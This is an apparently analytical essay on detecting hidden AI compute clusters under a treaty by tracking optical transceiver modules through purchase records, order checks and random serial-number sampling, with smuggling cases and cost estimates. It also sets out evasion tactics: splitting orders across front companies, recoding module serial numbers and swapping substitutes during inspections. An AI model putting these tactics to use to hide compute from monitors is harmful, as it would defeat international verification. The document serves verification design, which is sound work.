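Hyperscalers often buy directly from module makers. The buyer and the maker test the product together before it ships, so the maker knows its customer well. Applied Optoelectronics (AOI) announced its first large order for 1.6T modules in March 2026 and expected to start shipping early in the third quarter, once the modules had passed qualification (*AOI Receives First Volume Order of 1.6T Data Center Transceivers*, 2026). A hidden buyer who went through the same process would spend months dealing with the supplier's engineers.

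Other modules go through Nvidia, which sells them under its own name alongside its chips, or through companies that assemble servers. The module maker's record shows no buyer after Nvidia, so the monitor has to trace one or two further sales to find the owner.

Switch vendors are a third route. Cisco puts the racks, switches and modules for a whole cluster on a single parts list. From an order like this, the monitor can estimate how many GPUs the buyer is connecting without having to guess how many modules each one needs.

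Sales through distributors are the hardest for the monitor to trace. Distributors buy stock before they know who will buy it from them, so the factory has no final customer to report. The monitor would have to require distributors to keep and share their own sales records, and there are many more distributors than module makers.

### Who buys from Innolight and AOI

Most sales go to very few customers. Zhitong Finance reports that Innolight's five largest customers accounted for 76% of its revenue in 2025 and 82% in the first quarter of 2026, when the largest accounted for 25%. Innolight made more than $5 billion of the roughly $19 billion in data-center optics sales that Cignal AI counted for 2025, ahead of Eoptolink and Coherent.

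AOI is far smaller and depends on even fewer buyers. Microsoft accounted for 28.8% of its 2025 revenue, according to figures compiled by Medici List. AOI also sells cable television equipment, and data-center products brought in 42.9% of revenue. If Microsoft bought only data-center products, it accounted for two thirds of AOI's data-center sales. On the same assumption for both companies, Microsoft and Oracle made up 94% of those sales in 2024.

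AOI publicizes its large orders, which gives some idea of how big a normal order is. The next table converts four of them into the number of GPUs they could connect.

| What the customer ordered | Value | Modules | GPUs they could connect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800G modules, first order | $53 million | 53,000–118,000 | 9,000–20,000 |
| 800G modules, follow-on order | $71 million | 71,000–158,000 | 12,000–26,000 |
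| 1.6T modules, one order | over $200 million | 100,000–220,000 | 40,000–89,000 |
| 800G modules, minimum purchase for 2027 | $1.5 billion | 1.5–3.3 million | 250,000–560,000 |

The first two figures are from Converge Digest, and the last is from Semiconductor Today's *AOI announces multi-year long-term agreement with tier-1 hyperscale data-center customer*. The conversions assume $450 to $1,000 for an 800G module and twice that for a 1.6T module, which is a guess. They also assume a three-layer network with six 800G modules per GPU or, where the switches use 1.6T modules, 2.5 of those per GPU. The hyperscalers may well use some of these modules for something other than AI.

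By these figures, the modules for a hidden cluster of 10,000 GPUs would cost $27 million to $60 million, about as much as AOI's first 800G order. Whether anyone noticed would depend on the supplier. 赵 reports in *AAOI二季度营收同比增86.4%* that AOI's 800G sales were only $12.8 million in the second quarter of 2026. The cluster's order would therefore have been a major event for AOI, but it would equal only a day or two of Innolight's sales.

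This difference will probably shrink as smaller suppliers grow. AOI expects to be able to make more than 500,000 modules of 800G and 1.6T a month by the end of 2026, and Innolight plans to add capacity for up to 50 million modules a year within three years.

### How many buyers are this large

Nobody publishes a count of the companies that buy at the scale of 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs a year, but the concentration figures allow a rough estimate.

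Suppose manufacturers ship 80 million modules a year and the five largest buyers take 76% of them, the same share as at Innolight. All other buyers share the remaining 19 million. If each of them bought 600,000, enough for 100,000 GPUs, there could be only 32 of them. If each bought 60,000, enough for 10,000 GPUs, there could be 320. In practice, buyers' orders differ in size, so the number of buyers that large must be lower in both cases.

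The central estimate assumes that a buyer's purchases are inversely proportional to its rank to the power of 1.5, so the twentieth-largest buys about a third as much as the tenth. About 11 companies, including the top five, would then buy enough for 100,000 GPUs a year, about 50 enough for 10,000, and about 240 enough for 1,000. With a steeper decline, based on the square of the rank, the numbers of companies are about 13, 42 and 130.

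The estimate depends on the assumption that other manufacturers' customers are as concentrated as Innolight's. It also counts companies that buy from module makers, and some of those companies resell the modules. One large purchase by Nvidia may end up in dozens of clusters, so there are more final owners than first buyers, especially at the smaller sizes.

A few analysts could get to know every company that buys at the scale of 100,000 GPUs. If the monitor tested 50 buyers a year with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, it would get two or three false alarms and could settle most of them by sending a letter asking for an explanation. With 240 buyers, it would get about 12. Small companies buy a lot one year and almost nothing the next, so the real number of false alarms would be higher unless the monitor also used construction plans.

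### Switches leave a longer trail

A hidden cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs about 10,000 switches. At 64 ports each, those switches have 640,000 ports, about a fifth of the nearly 3 million 800G ports a year that Arista was shipping in mid-2025.

The number of vendors is manageable. Dell'Oro Group, in a list reproduced by IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, names eight companies likely to benefit from growing switch sales: Accton, Arista, Celestica, Cisco, HPE/Juniper, H3C, Huawei and NVIDIA. The list adds "and others". Huawei and H3C are Chinese, so a Chinese project could buy its switches at home, and a monitor without access to those two companies' sales records would miss such a purchase.

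Buyers of switches also stay in contact with the vendor after the sale. In Cisco's design, a cloud controller configures and monitors each switch through its management port. Cisco also takes all the customer's support calls, including those about other companies' parts, before passing them on. Someone hiding a cluster could hardly use this service without telling Cisco roughly how many switches they have. They could choose switches that work without a vendor's cloud and forgo support, but then their own engineers would have to debug a network of 10,000 switches alone. A smuggler might struggle to find engineers who can do this, though a state could.

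Buyers also need switches and modules at about the same time, so the monitor can check orders for one against orders for the other. 赵 reports that AOI expected to lose $20 million to $25 million of 100G module sales in the third quarter of 2026 because one customer couldn't get enough switches to plug them into. The monitor has reason to ask about a company that orders 600,000 modules and no switches, because it has either bought the switches somewhere else or is buying for someone who has.

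### A newcomer places one large order

The easiest purchase to notice is a large order from a company that has never bought modules before and has declared no cluster. Random variation hardly matters, because the company is expected to buy none. A monitor could investigate every order above 6,000 modules that doesn't match a declared site. This would set the detection threshold at about 1,000 GPUs in a standard three-layer network, or 4,000 accelerators in a network that uses as few modules per accelerator as Google's. Detection would be limited by how many investigations the monitor can carry out and how good they are.

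A case from the chip trade suggests that noticing an unusual order is easier than stopping it. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of Nvidia hardware for a Chinese electrical appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. The inspection apparently didn't stop the deal, since Epoch AI includes William's 2,400 chips in its database of diverted chips, which leaves out attempts known to have failed.

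A module order for the same cluster would have stood out much less. At four modules per GPU, 2,400 GPUs need 9,600 modules, which would cost $4 million to $10 million. A module order would reach $120 million only for a cluster of about 20,000 to 44,000 GPUs. Suppliers who apply the same dollar limit to modules as to chips would therefore miss all but the largest clusters. An agreement would need a separate limit for modules, preferably based on the number of modules rather than their price.

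The shortage also makes it harder for a new buyer to get modules. KGI's *光收發模組升級，OCS、CPO 將接棒* (2026) expects long-term contracts, prepayment and joint ventures to replace spot purchases of the scarce laser materials and parts, making it very hard for a company without reserved supplies to enter the market. That forecast is about module makers and their suppliers, but the scarcity also affects the makers' customers. A new buyer who wants 600,000 modules would probably have to approach several makers months ahead, ready to pay. This obstacle will disappear when supplies improve.

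### A cloud company buys 5% more than it declares

Under the assumptions above, each of the five largest buyers purchases about 12 million modules a year on average. If one of them bought 5% more than its declared clusters use, the extra 600,000 modules would connect the same 100,000-GPU cluster as before.

No single order would look strange. The company orders hundreds of thousands of modules at a time, from suppliers it has used for years, for delivery to places where it has data centers. If an inspector asked about the extra 5%, the company could say it was for spares, which would be believable.

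The monitor's only option is to compare the number of modules this company bought with the number inspectors can count at its sites. The calculation is the same as for the world total, but the numbers are smaller.

| Typical error in the company's balance | Chance of detecting a 5% excess | Smallest cluster found with 95% probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 26% | 330,000 GPUs |
| 3% | 51% | 200,000 GPUs |
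| 1% | nearly 100% | 66,000 GPUs |

(The false-alarm rate is 5% for each company, and the cluster uses six modules per GPU.)

This threshold is lower than the 440,000 GPUs that a 1% error gives for the world total. A 1% error is also more realistic for one company with good inventory software than for the whole world. But the company could falsify its inventory records, so the low threshold holds only if inspectors visit the sites and count the equipment.

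A similar gap has already appeared in chip purchases, at a much less careful company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to a news report quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 are 37% of the imports, far more than record-keeping errors could plausibly explain, but Epoch AI's model still allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. Investigators who find such a gap would still have to trace where the goods went.

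### A hundred small buyers work for one state

A state could also split the purchase. If 100 companies each bought 6,000 modules, each order would cost $3 million to $6 million and look like an order for the network of a legitimate 1,000-GPU cluster.

Splitting makes each order less unusual but increases the number of orders that could go wrong. If each of *n* orders has an independent probability *p* of exposure, then

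chance that at least one is exposed = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table shows how small *p* must be for the whole operation to have an even chance of escaping notice.

| Number of orders | Modules in each | Cost of each | Exposure risk per order that gives a 50% risk overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 600,000 | $270–600 million | 50% |
| 10 | 60,000 | $27–60 million | 6.7% |
| 100 | 6,000 | $2.7–6 million | 0.7% |
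| 1,000 | 600 | $270,000–600,000 | 0.07% |

Splitting a purchase into smaller orders therefore helps the cheat only if the risk per order falls faster than the number of orders rises. The risk probably falls sharply once orders are too small for anyone to review, so the size below which monitors stop looking matters a great deal. If monitors ignored orders below 6,000 modules, a patient buyer would stay just under that number. A monitor can respond by adding up each buyer's orders over a year and reviewing some small orders at random.

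The formula also leaves out what happens after one order is discovered. The monitor has found 6,000 modules, enough for 1,000 GPUs, but still has to discover that the other 99 companies exist. Analysts do this by looking for shared directors, addresses and owners. WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026), a study of the suppliers selling banned Nvidia chips to Tsinghua University in Beijing, started from 54 procurement records. By tracing corporate ownership, management networks and shared identifiers, WireScreen connected the suppliers to many firms that do not appear in the records. So the orders are not really independent. Finding one can expose a whole network of carelessly set up front companies, though a careful network may lose only one member and continue operating.

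Small buyers might also be noticeable as a group. If about 130 to 240 companies normally buy enough modules for 1,000 GPUs or more, another 100 appearing in one year would be easy to notice. The increase would be harder to see if the new companies buy from distributors, because the monitor may not be able to count the distributors' customers.

Splitting the order creates problems for the state too. Resellers of smuggled chips charge one and a half to two times the original price, according to Epoch AI. A similar markup would add between $135 million and $600 million to the cost of 600,000 modules, which a state could afford. Delay may be a bigger problem, because suppliers serve their contract customers first in a shortage and small new buyers have to wait. Each of the hundred companies also needs a director, a bank account and a warehouse, so several hundred people would know something odd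 was going on. All the modules would then have to be shipped to the same place.

### Evidence from smuggled chips

Nobody has tested order checks on transceivers. The closest comparison is the American effort to keep advanced Nvidia chips out of China, which depends on sellers and officials noticing suspicious buyers. That effort has partly failed, because chips equivalent to somewhere between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had got through by the end of 2025.

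Epoch AI estimated that range in two ways. One uses evidence of chips being diverted from the legitimate supply chain, mostly from indictments and investigative journalism. These cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowered this figure to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100e.

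The resale evidence covers the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters counted between 70 and 100 sellers and asked some of them how much they sold. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for how many chips each sold per year, then added an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

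The two results are close, as they should be, since every smuggled chip must be both diverted and delivered. But both ranges are very wide, with upper ends about nine and ten times their lower ends, so some overlap was to be expected. The blended median of 660,000 shouldn't be taken as a measurement.

The diversion cases differ greatly in size, which matters for designing order checks. The case against employees of the server maker Supermicro involves about 141,000 H100e, and Megaspeed's missing chips come to about 111,000. Together they make up 89% of the total. This could mean that most smuggling happens in a few very large schemes, or equally that very large schemes are the ones people find.

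In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say that a front company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers and had nowhere to store or use most of them. Anyone who had compared its orders with its data centers could have seen the mismatch. American officials eventually put a hold on shipments to the company, but by then, if the indictment is right, a large part of the equipment had gone to China, including $510 million worth of servers in April and May of 2025 alone. A rule that relies on the seller to report unusual customers would not have helped, because insiders at the seller were allegedly directing the orders.

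Other deals are much smaller. One dealer told *The New York Times* that companies bought 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. At four modules per GPU, networking these chips would take between 800 and 8,000 modules per purchase.

The fraction of smuggling that gets caught would be a rough guide to how well order checks work. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the figure is an informed guess about smuggling rather than a measured success rate for export controls.

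#### Small purchases in public records

In September, the research group C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government procurement records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate registries for restricted Nvidia chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Companies without credentials sold the chips as part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars. C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

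Outsiders with no legal powers were able to find 56 chips, a purchase too small to show up in a world total. But the universities left a record because they have to publish their contracts, which the builder of a secret cluster would not do.

The quantities are also very small. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 per chip, the 50 shipments contained roughly 450 chips. Even with the universities' 56 added, that is less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the flow, since it counted only chips named in the documents. This kind of search would miss shipments declared as "server" or "network equipment".

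C4ADS's third subject, Megaspeed, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia products between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS describes a web of owners who may have ties to China. So a very large buyer that its supplier knew well could operate for years while outsiders remained unsure who owned it.

#### How a treaty would change the problem

Monitors under a treaty would have several advantages over American export officials. The United States enforces its rules alone, against buyers in a country where reselling the chips is legal, and prosecutors have to prove each crime in court. Under a treaty, China's government would have agreed to the rules and accepted inspections, and a monitor would need only enough suspicion to request one. C4ADS wants export officials to verify who is using the chips after the sale, which a treaty could make routine.

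The treaty monitor's job is harder in other ways. Much of Epoch AI's evidence comes from the resale market, where smugglers have to advertise to find customers. A government buying for its own secret project has no need to advertise, so half of the evidence would be missing. The monitor also has to find the shipments sooner. A conviction three years after the shipment can satisfy prosecutors, but by then a hidden cluster could have finished training its models.

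A hidden cluster's transceivers might never cross a border. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that about 450,000 smuggled chips reached China in 2024 and 2025. Connecting them in standard two-layer clusters would have required about 1.8 million transceivers. The owners could have bought these from a domestic supplier, since Chinese companies make more than half of the world's transceivers. A monitor would find these purchases only if Chinese manufacturers also reported their domestic orders and named the buyers.

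## What tracing a random sample of modules could show

A monitor who uses only totals and orders learns only what people have written down about their modules. The monitor could also pick modules at random and ask their owners to show them. On optimistic assumptions, a few hundred checks a year would be enough to find a hidden cluster of 100,000 GPUs. The most important of those assumptions is that honest owners can find all their modules.

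### From the factory to a port

The procedure would have four steps:

1. Each manufacturer enters the serial number and buyer of every module it ships in a register.
2. Each owner adds the module's location, down to the port it sits in, and updates the entry after moving, selling or scrapping it.
3. An inspector draws serial numbers at random from the whole register.
4. The owner has a short time to show each module in the port given in the register, or to prove that someone destroyed it.

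Owners have to report each module's location before the sample is drawn. Otherwise, someone with a hidden cluster could wait to see which modules were picked, then unplug those few and move them to a declared site.

Each module already stores most of the identity data in a small memory that the switch can read. Under OIF's *Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS)* (2024), an industry standard for managing modules, this memory holds the vendor's name, a part number, a serial number of up to 16 characters and the date of manufacture. An operator's software can therefore list the modules in a building without anyone inspecting them in person.

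However, these entries are text that people can change. OIF allows a vendor to leave the serial number unspecified by filling the field with zeros, and the vendor name can be that of a reseller. The memory also contains a one-byte checksum, calculated by adding up the stored values. This can reveal accidental damage, but a forger who changes the serial number can calculate a new checksum.

Reprogrammed modules are also traded legitimately. Carritech (2026), a vendor that writes about this practice, explains that a switch may reject a working module because it doesn't recognize the stored identity. Dealers and engineers rewrite the module's memory to avoid this. GBC Photonics' *Build universal optical transceivers with our Smart Recode Device 5 (SRD 5)* describes a portable, phone-operated device that can do this for modules of up to 1.6T. Passwords may not offer much protection. In 2016,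 an engineer wrote on the NANOG mailing list for network operators that Chinese suppliers either set no password or would give it to customers who asked. This evidence is old and concerns slower modules, but the recoding business clearly continues.

OIF's 2024 version of the standard adds an optional, much stronger form of identification. The manufacturer gives the module a digital certificate and a secret key. An inspector sends the module a random challenge, the module signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the certificate. Someone who copies the module's serial number doesn't get the key. *CMIS Command Data Block (CDB)* (Lim and Forsythe, 2024) lists these commands as new in that version, so modules built to earlier versions lack them. A manufacturer helping someone cheat could put the same key in two modules.

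### A few hundred checks

Suppose a share *h* of the modules in the register is in a hidden cluster, and the owner can never produce one of these modules on request. Each draw then has a probability of 1 − *h* of landing on an honest module. The chance that all *n* draws do so is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, which gives

probability of finding at least one hidden module = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, the inspector needs ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *h*) checks, or roughly 3 ÷ *h*.

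A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with six modules each would contain 0.75% of the 80 million modules shipped in a year. A 95% chance of finding at least one of them would require 398 random checks. It would require 213 checks if the hidden share were 1.4%, the top of the Plan A range, and about 2,994 if it were 0.1%, the bottom.

For a given share of hidden modules, the total number of modules hardly affects the number of checks needed, for the same reason that a pollster needs about as many respondents for a large country as for a small one. An inspector would need 389 checks if 60 of 8,000 modules were hidden, and 398 if 600,000 of 80 million were.

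Which modules the register includes does matter, because it can change the hidden share. If the register covers three years of shipments at 80 million a year, the same 600,000 modules are only 0.25% of the total, and finding one takes about 1,200 checks. The owner of a hidden cluster can also lower the share by using fewer modules per accelerator. At 1.5 modules per accelerator, as in Google's network, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would use 0.19% of one year's modules, and finding one would take about 1,600 checks.

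Even so, sampling looks far stronger than checking totals. With a 1% error in the balance of shipments against installations, the smallest detectable cluster has about 440,000 GPUs. About 3,000 random checks could find a cluster of 13,000. To match this, the error in the balance would have to fall to about 0.03%. Sampling appears to avoid the problem because the inspector only has to find one module in the wrong place and doesn't need to know the total precisely.

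A clean sample can show, with a stated confidence, that the share of modules in hidden clusters is below some level, but not that it is zero. The North American Plant Protection Organization notes the same limit when inspectors sample for pests. If a monitor checks 398 modules and finds none in a hidden cluster, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.75% of modules are in one. For 99% confidence, it would need to check 612.

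### Honest modules that nobody can find

All these figures depend on honest owners being able to find every module, but a technician may throw away a broken one without recording it, or swap two during a repair. A dealer may recode a module and forget to update the register. A module costs perhaps $450 to $1,000, so its owner has less reason to keep track of it than of a $30,000 accelerator.

Let *u* be the share of honest modules that nobody can trace. The share of missing modules in the whole register is then

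*m* = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *u*.

If *u* is 2% and nobody is cheating, 2% of the sampled modules will be missing. If there is also a hidden share of 0.75%, 2.735% will be missing. A single missing module no longer means much, so the inspector has to tell these two rates apart. Factories have a similar problem when they decide whether to accept a delivery. The standard approach, as in Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, is to choose an acceptable defect rate, an unacceptable one, and the permitted risks of rejecting a good delivery and accepting a bad one.

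With a 5% risk of error each way, the number of checks is approximately

*n* = [1.645 × (√(*u*(1 − *u*)) + √(*m*(1 − *m*))) ÷ (*m* − *u*)]².

For missing-module rates of 2% without a hidden cluster and 2.735% with one, this gives about 4,600 checks. The inspector would expect to find around 92 modules missing without the cluster and 126 with it, and would raise the alarm at 108 or more.

The following table is an illustration for 80 million registered modules, assuming six modules per GPU in the hidden cluster.

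| Hidden share | GPUs in the hidden cluster | Checks if all honest modules are traceable | Checks if 0.5% are untraceable | Checks if 2% are untraceable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4% | 187,000 | 213 | 600 | 1,500 |
| 0.75% | 100,000 | 398 | 1,600 | 4,600 |
| 0.1% | 13,000 | 2,994 | 60,000 | 226,000 |

The last two columns also depend on the inspector knowing the honest rate exactly, which is unrealistic. Rearranging the equation for *m* shows why this matters:

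*h* = (*m* − *u*) ÷ (1 − *u*).

Checking more modules improves the estimate of *m* but provides no information about *u*. Suppose inspectors check all 80 million modules and find that exactly 2.735% are missing. The hidden share is 0.75% if the honest rate is 2%, and zero if the honest rate is 2.735%. Inspectors who know only that the honest rate is between 2% and 3% can't distinguish these cases, even after checking every module.

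To rule out an innocent explanation, the missing rate has to be above 3%. If the true honest rate is 2%, the missing rate reaches 3% only when at least (3% − 2%) ÷ (1 − 2%), or 1.02%, of all modules are hidden. That is about 816,000 modules, enough for 136,000 GPUs. So if the rate of honest losses is uncertain by one percentage point, a worldwide sample cannot reliably detect a hidden cluster of 100,000 GPUs, however many modules the inspector checks.

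A similar problem limits the totals, where the monitor can't tell theft from bad bookkeeping. But with sampling, each missing module has a serial number, a manufacturer and a last known owner that inspectors can investigate, unlike an unexplained difference in the totals. Nuclear inspectors already work this way. When a measured item differs too much from its record, they look for the cause, according to *The effectiveness of sampling plans*.

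### Checking the rest of the delivery

When an inspector can't find a sampled module, the most useful follow-up is probably to look for others from the same delivery. If a front company bought 6,000 modules and sent them all to a hidden cluster, the next ten from that delivery will be missing too. If a technician lost a single module, nearly all the others will still be in their ports.

This test can separate the two explanations even when nobody knows the honest rate, but it has two weaknesses. Honest owners sometimes lose whole deliveries, for example when a reseller goes bankrupt and its records disappear. A cheat can also take a few modules from each of many legitimate deliveries, so that most of the modules delivered with a missing one are where they should be.

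Sampling whole batches in the first draw to save effort can make the inspector much less likely to find the cluster than sampling single modules. Suppose manufacturers ship modules in batches of 1,000, and the hidden cluster has 600 complete batches out of 80,000. An inspector who picks four batches and checks every module in them makes 4,000 checks but has only a 3% chance of finding the cluster. Drawing 398 single modules from the whole register gives a 95% chance.

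Honest losses also cluster within deliveries, which makes the missing rate less predictable. If the inspector checks *k* modules from each delivery and the correlation between their losses is *r*, the required sample grows by a factor of about 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*. With ten modules per delivery and a correlation of 0.1, it rises from 4,600 checks to about 8,700. Plant inspectors face a similar problem because pests are often concentrated in a few boxes, and NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling* has a separate statistical model for this case.

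### One company at a time

Inspectors can more easily find a cheat who takes modules from legitimate deliveries if they sample each large owner separately. The cloud company that buys 12 million modules a year and diverts 600,000 of them would be hiding 0.75% of the world's modules but 5% of its own. If honest owners lose 2% of their modules, inspectors would expect 6.9% of this company's to be missing, and they could tell the two rates apart with about 175 checks.

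Uncertainty about honest losses also matters less here. With the same one-percentage-point uncertainty, the threshold for this company would be about 122,000 modules, or 20,000 GPUs. The inspector could also compare companies. If four of the five largest buyers are each missing 2% of their modules and the fifth is missing 7%, the fifth would need to explain the difference.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider, was missing 37% of the GPUs it had imported. Checking seven of the imported GPUs at random would have had a 95% chance of showing that at least one was missing.

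### Ways to beat the sample

#### Modules outside the register

Inspectors can only sample modules that are in the register. If a government tells its own manufacturer to leave 600,000 modules out, no sample, however large, will include any of them. The same is true of modules the cheat bought before the register existed, unless inspectors manage to add them afterwards.

The inspector could also pick ports at declared sites and check that the modules in them are registered. This would expose a manufacturer that sold unregistered modules to ordinary customers as well as to the hidden cluster. It wouldn't help if all the unregistered modules went to the hidden cluster.

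Accelerators are easier to register completely than transceivers, which come from many more companies. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory of who owns each AI chip and notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips. Inspectors could watch the production lines and follow the chips from there.

#### A false location

If the hidden cluster held 0.75% of all modules, a random sample of 398 would include an average of three from it. The owner would need to fake only those three, not all 600,000. A cloud company with millions of legitimate modules could take one from a shelf, write a missing module's serial number into its memory and plug it into the declared port.

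If such a trick succeeds with probability *f*, the chance of detection falls to

1 − (1 − *h* × (1 − *f*))ⁿ.

If a cheat can get away with swapping in a substitute module 90% of the time, the number of checks needed rises from 398 to about 4,000, even if every honest module is traceable. If the swap always works, sampling is useless. The certificate would make swapping much harder, because the substitute couldn't sign the inspector's challenge with the right key. For older modules, the inspector would have to arrive without warning or compare physical features that are hard to copy.

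Asking owners to mail in sampled modules wouldn't work well against a hidden cluster, because the owner still has the module and could unplug it and send it in. A chip smuggler would find this harder, because they can't easily get a chip back after selling it.

#### Refusal of access

Some owners will refuse to let inspectors in, some of them for legitimate reasons such as military secrecy or a contract with a customer. If the inspector leaves refusals out of the count, a cheat can refuse whenever a hidden module is sampled. If the inspector counts them as missing, honest refusals increase *u*, and even a 1% refusal rate is larger than the hidden share of 0.75%.

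Shavit treats refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, and suggests that owners who don't want inspectors in their data centers could bring the selected chips to a neutral site. A supervised handover could work for transceivers. An inspector would wait outside the server hall while a technician fetched the selected module from its port within a few minutes. This protects most secrets, but the inspector has to trust that the technician took the module from the right port and didn't swap it for a substitute.

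### Modules, orders and sites

An inspector could sample orders instead of modules and ask each buyer to account for everything in the order. The records could then be less detailed, but the result would depend heavily on how the inspector selects the orders.

Suppose manufacturers fill 20,000 orders a year, and the owner of the hidden cluster buys all 600,000 modules in one order. If every order is equally likely to be selected, the inspector has to check 19,000 to have a 95% chance of including that one. If the owner splits the purchase into 100 orders, about 590 checks are enough. Splitting helps the owner avoid looking unusual, but it makes a random draw more likely to include one of the owner's orders.

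The inspector can avoid this weakness by giving larger orders a proportionally larger chance of selection. The simplest way is to draw a module at random and then examine the order it came from. The single large order then has a 0.75% chance of being selected in each draw, the same as the 100 small orders combined.

Sites are the worst unit to sample when looking for a hidden cluster, because a hidden site would not be on the list of declared data centers. Visits can still catch an operator who claims to have installed more modules than it did, and an inspector can check hundreds of modules in one trip. It therefore makes sense to sample modules, group them by location and visit those locations.

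Module sampling, like a world total, works just as well when the cheat spreads the accelerators over many sites, as long as the number of modules stays the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a similar reason for tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers.

### Nuclear fuel and AI chips

The IAEA has long used this kind of sampling. Its inspectors choose a sample large enough that, if a bomb's worth of material is missing, they have a good chance of picking at least one item that someone has tampered with.

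*Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a reactor pond with 2,500 used fuel assemblies. Each assembly has 96 fuel pins and contains about 2 kilograms of plutonium. Someone who wanted 8 kilograms could empty four assemblies, which would leave few altered assemblies to find, or take one pin from each of 384, which would make each alteration hard to see.

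The inspectors have three instruments. The quickest takes a few seconds per assembly but detects a theft only when all the pins are gone. A digital camera takes a minute or two and can detect when 30% are missing. A scanner can detect one missing pin but takes about seven minutes. To have a 90% chance of catching the thief, whichever of these strategies they used, an experienced inspector would make 172 quick checks, 543 with the camera and 379 with the scanner. That is 1,094 assemblies, nearly half of those in the pond, and about 53 hours of measurement, which Krieger and colleagues consider unrealistic. A 50% chance would take 17 hours.

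The plan needs so many checks because four assemblies are only 0.16% of the pond. In a population this small, the inspector also has to account for each check leaving fewer assemblies to choose from. The IAEA uses an approximate formula for this, and Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that it never adds more than three unnecessary checks in relevant cases.

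Transceiver inspectors could borrow the idea of combining easy and laborious checks. They could ask an operator's software to confirm thousands of serial numbers, require some of those modules to sign a challenge, and visit a smaller number. They would have to choose all three groups at random so that a cheat couldn't predict which modules they would visit.

Nuclear inspectors have a big advantage, however. Fuel assemblies are large, radioactive and all in one pond, so honest operators rarely mislay one.

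#### Shavit's calculation for AI chips

Shavit applies a similar formula to accelerators, but inspectors would look for evidence of forbidden training as well as missing chips. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model in its memory. Inspectors would pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, check for tampering and read the records. The hidden share is then the fraction of chips that took part in a forbidden training run, multiplied by the chance that a chip saved a record during the relevant period.

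The number of checks needed depends on the size of the training run. Shavit gives these figures for a world with 10 million H100s, a 90% chance of detection and a run that lasts a year.

| Computation in the training run | H100s needed | Chip checks per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10²³ operations (GPT-3) | 10 | 2.4 million |
| 1 × 10²⁵ operations | 314 | 77,000 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations | 4,030 | 6,000 |
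| 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations | 412,000 | 58 |

If the chips were three times as fast, a run of 10²⁵ operations would need a third as many, and inspectors would have to make about 232,000 checks a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so this would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

All but the largest of these training runs need far fewer chips than the 100,000-GPU cluster has. Inspectors could catch these runs because a chip with a forbidden record is close to proof of a violation. A transceiver stores no record of what the cluster was training, so an inspector learns only whether it is where it should be. Manufacturers also often burn a serial number into an accelerator, whereas a dealer can rewrite the one in a transceiver's memory. Shavit allows for lost chips and suggests investigating any owner who loses many,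 but expects this to be rare.

#### Inspecting exported chips

Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, propose a simpler scheme for American export controls. Exporters would report their sales of advanced AI chips to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls. BIS would keep a register of owners outside the United States and could pick chips at random, then either inspect them or ask the owners to mail them in. Grunewald and Aird think about $50 million more for BIS would substantially reduce the risk of large-scale smuggling, partly by paying for measures like this.

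Later proposals go further than occasional checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors count the chips in data centers and install cameras to check that none leave. This could start immediately if governments allowed it. A chip could also prove its rough location remotely by answering messages from several servers so quickly that it couldn't be far away. Designers would need to protect the chip's secret key better than they do now, because someone who extracted it could fake the location.

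Inspectors could authenticate modules using OIF's optional certificate, published in 2024. OIF wrote it for network equipment to use, but modules that support it would need no hardware changes for inspectors to use it too. A transceiver isn't well suited to remote location checks, because it depends on the switch or server around it to pass on management messages.

### What a yearly programme would cost

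None of these proposals includes a budget for inspecting transceivers, so the following estimate is an illustration.

Suppose inspectors make 4,600 checks worldwide and another 900 at the five largest buyers. For each module in the worldwide sample that they can't find, they also look for ten of its neighbours, which adds 1,300 checks. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 checks per inspector, these 6,800 checks would need seven inspectors. At $400,000 a year each, including travel and support, the inspectors would cost about $3 million. Investigating 126 missing modules at $20,000 each would add $2.5 million.

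The register would probably cost more than the inspections. It might cost $10 million a year to run, and reporting locations would add $8 million to $80 million if owners spend between 10 cents and $1 on each of 80 million new modules. The whole programme, including inspections, would cost roughly $25 million to $95 million a year, or less than 0.3% of the cost of the modules at $450 each.

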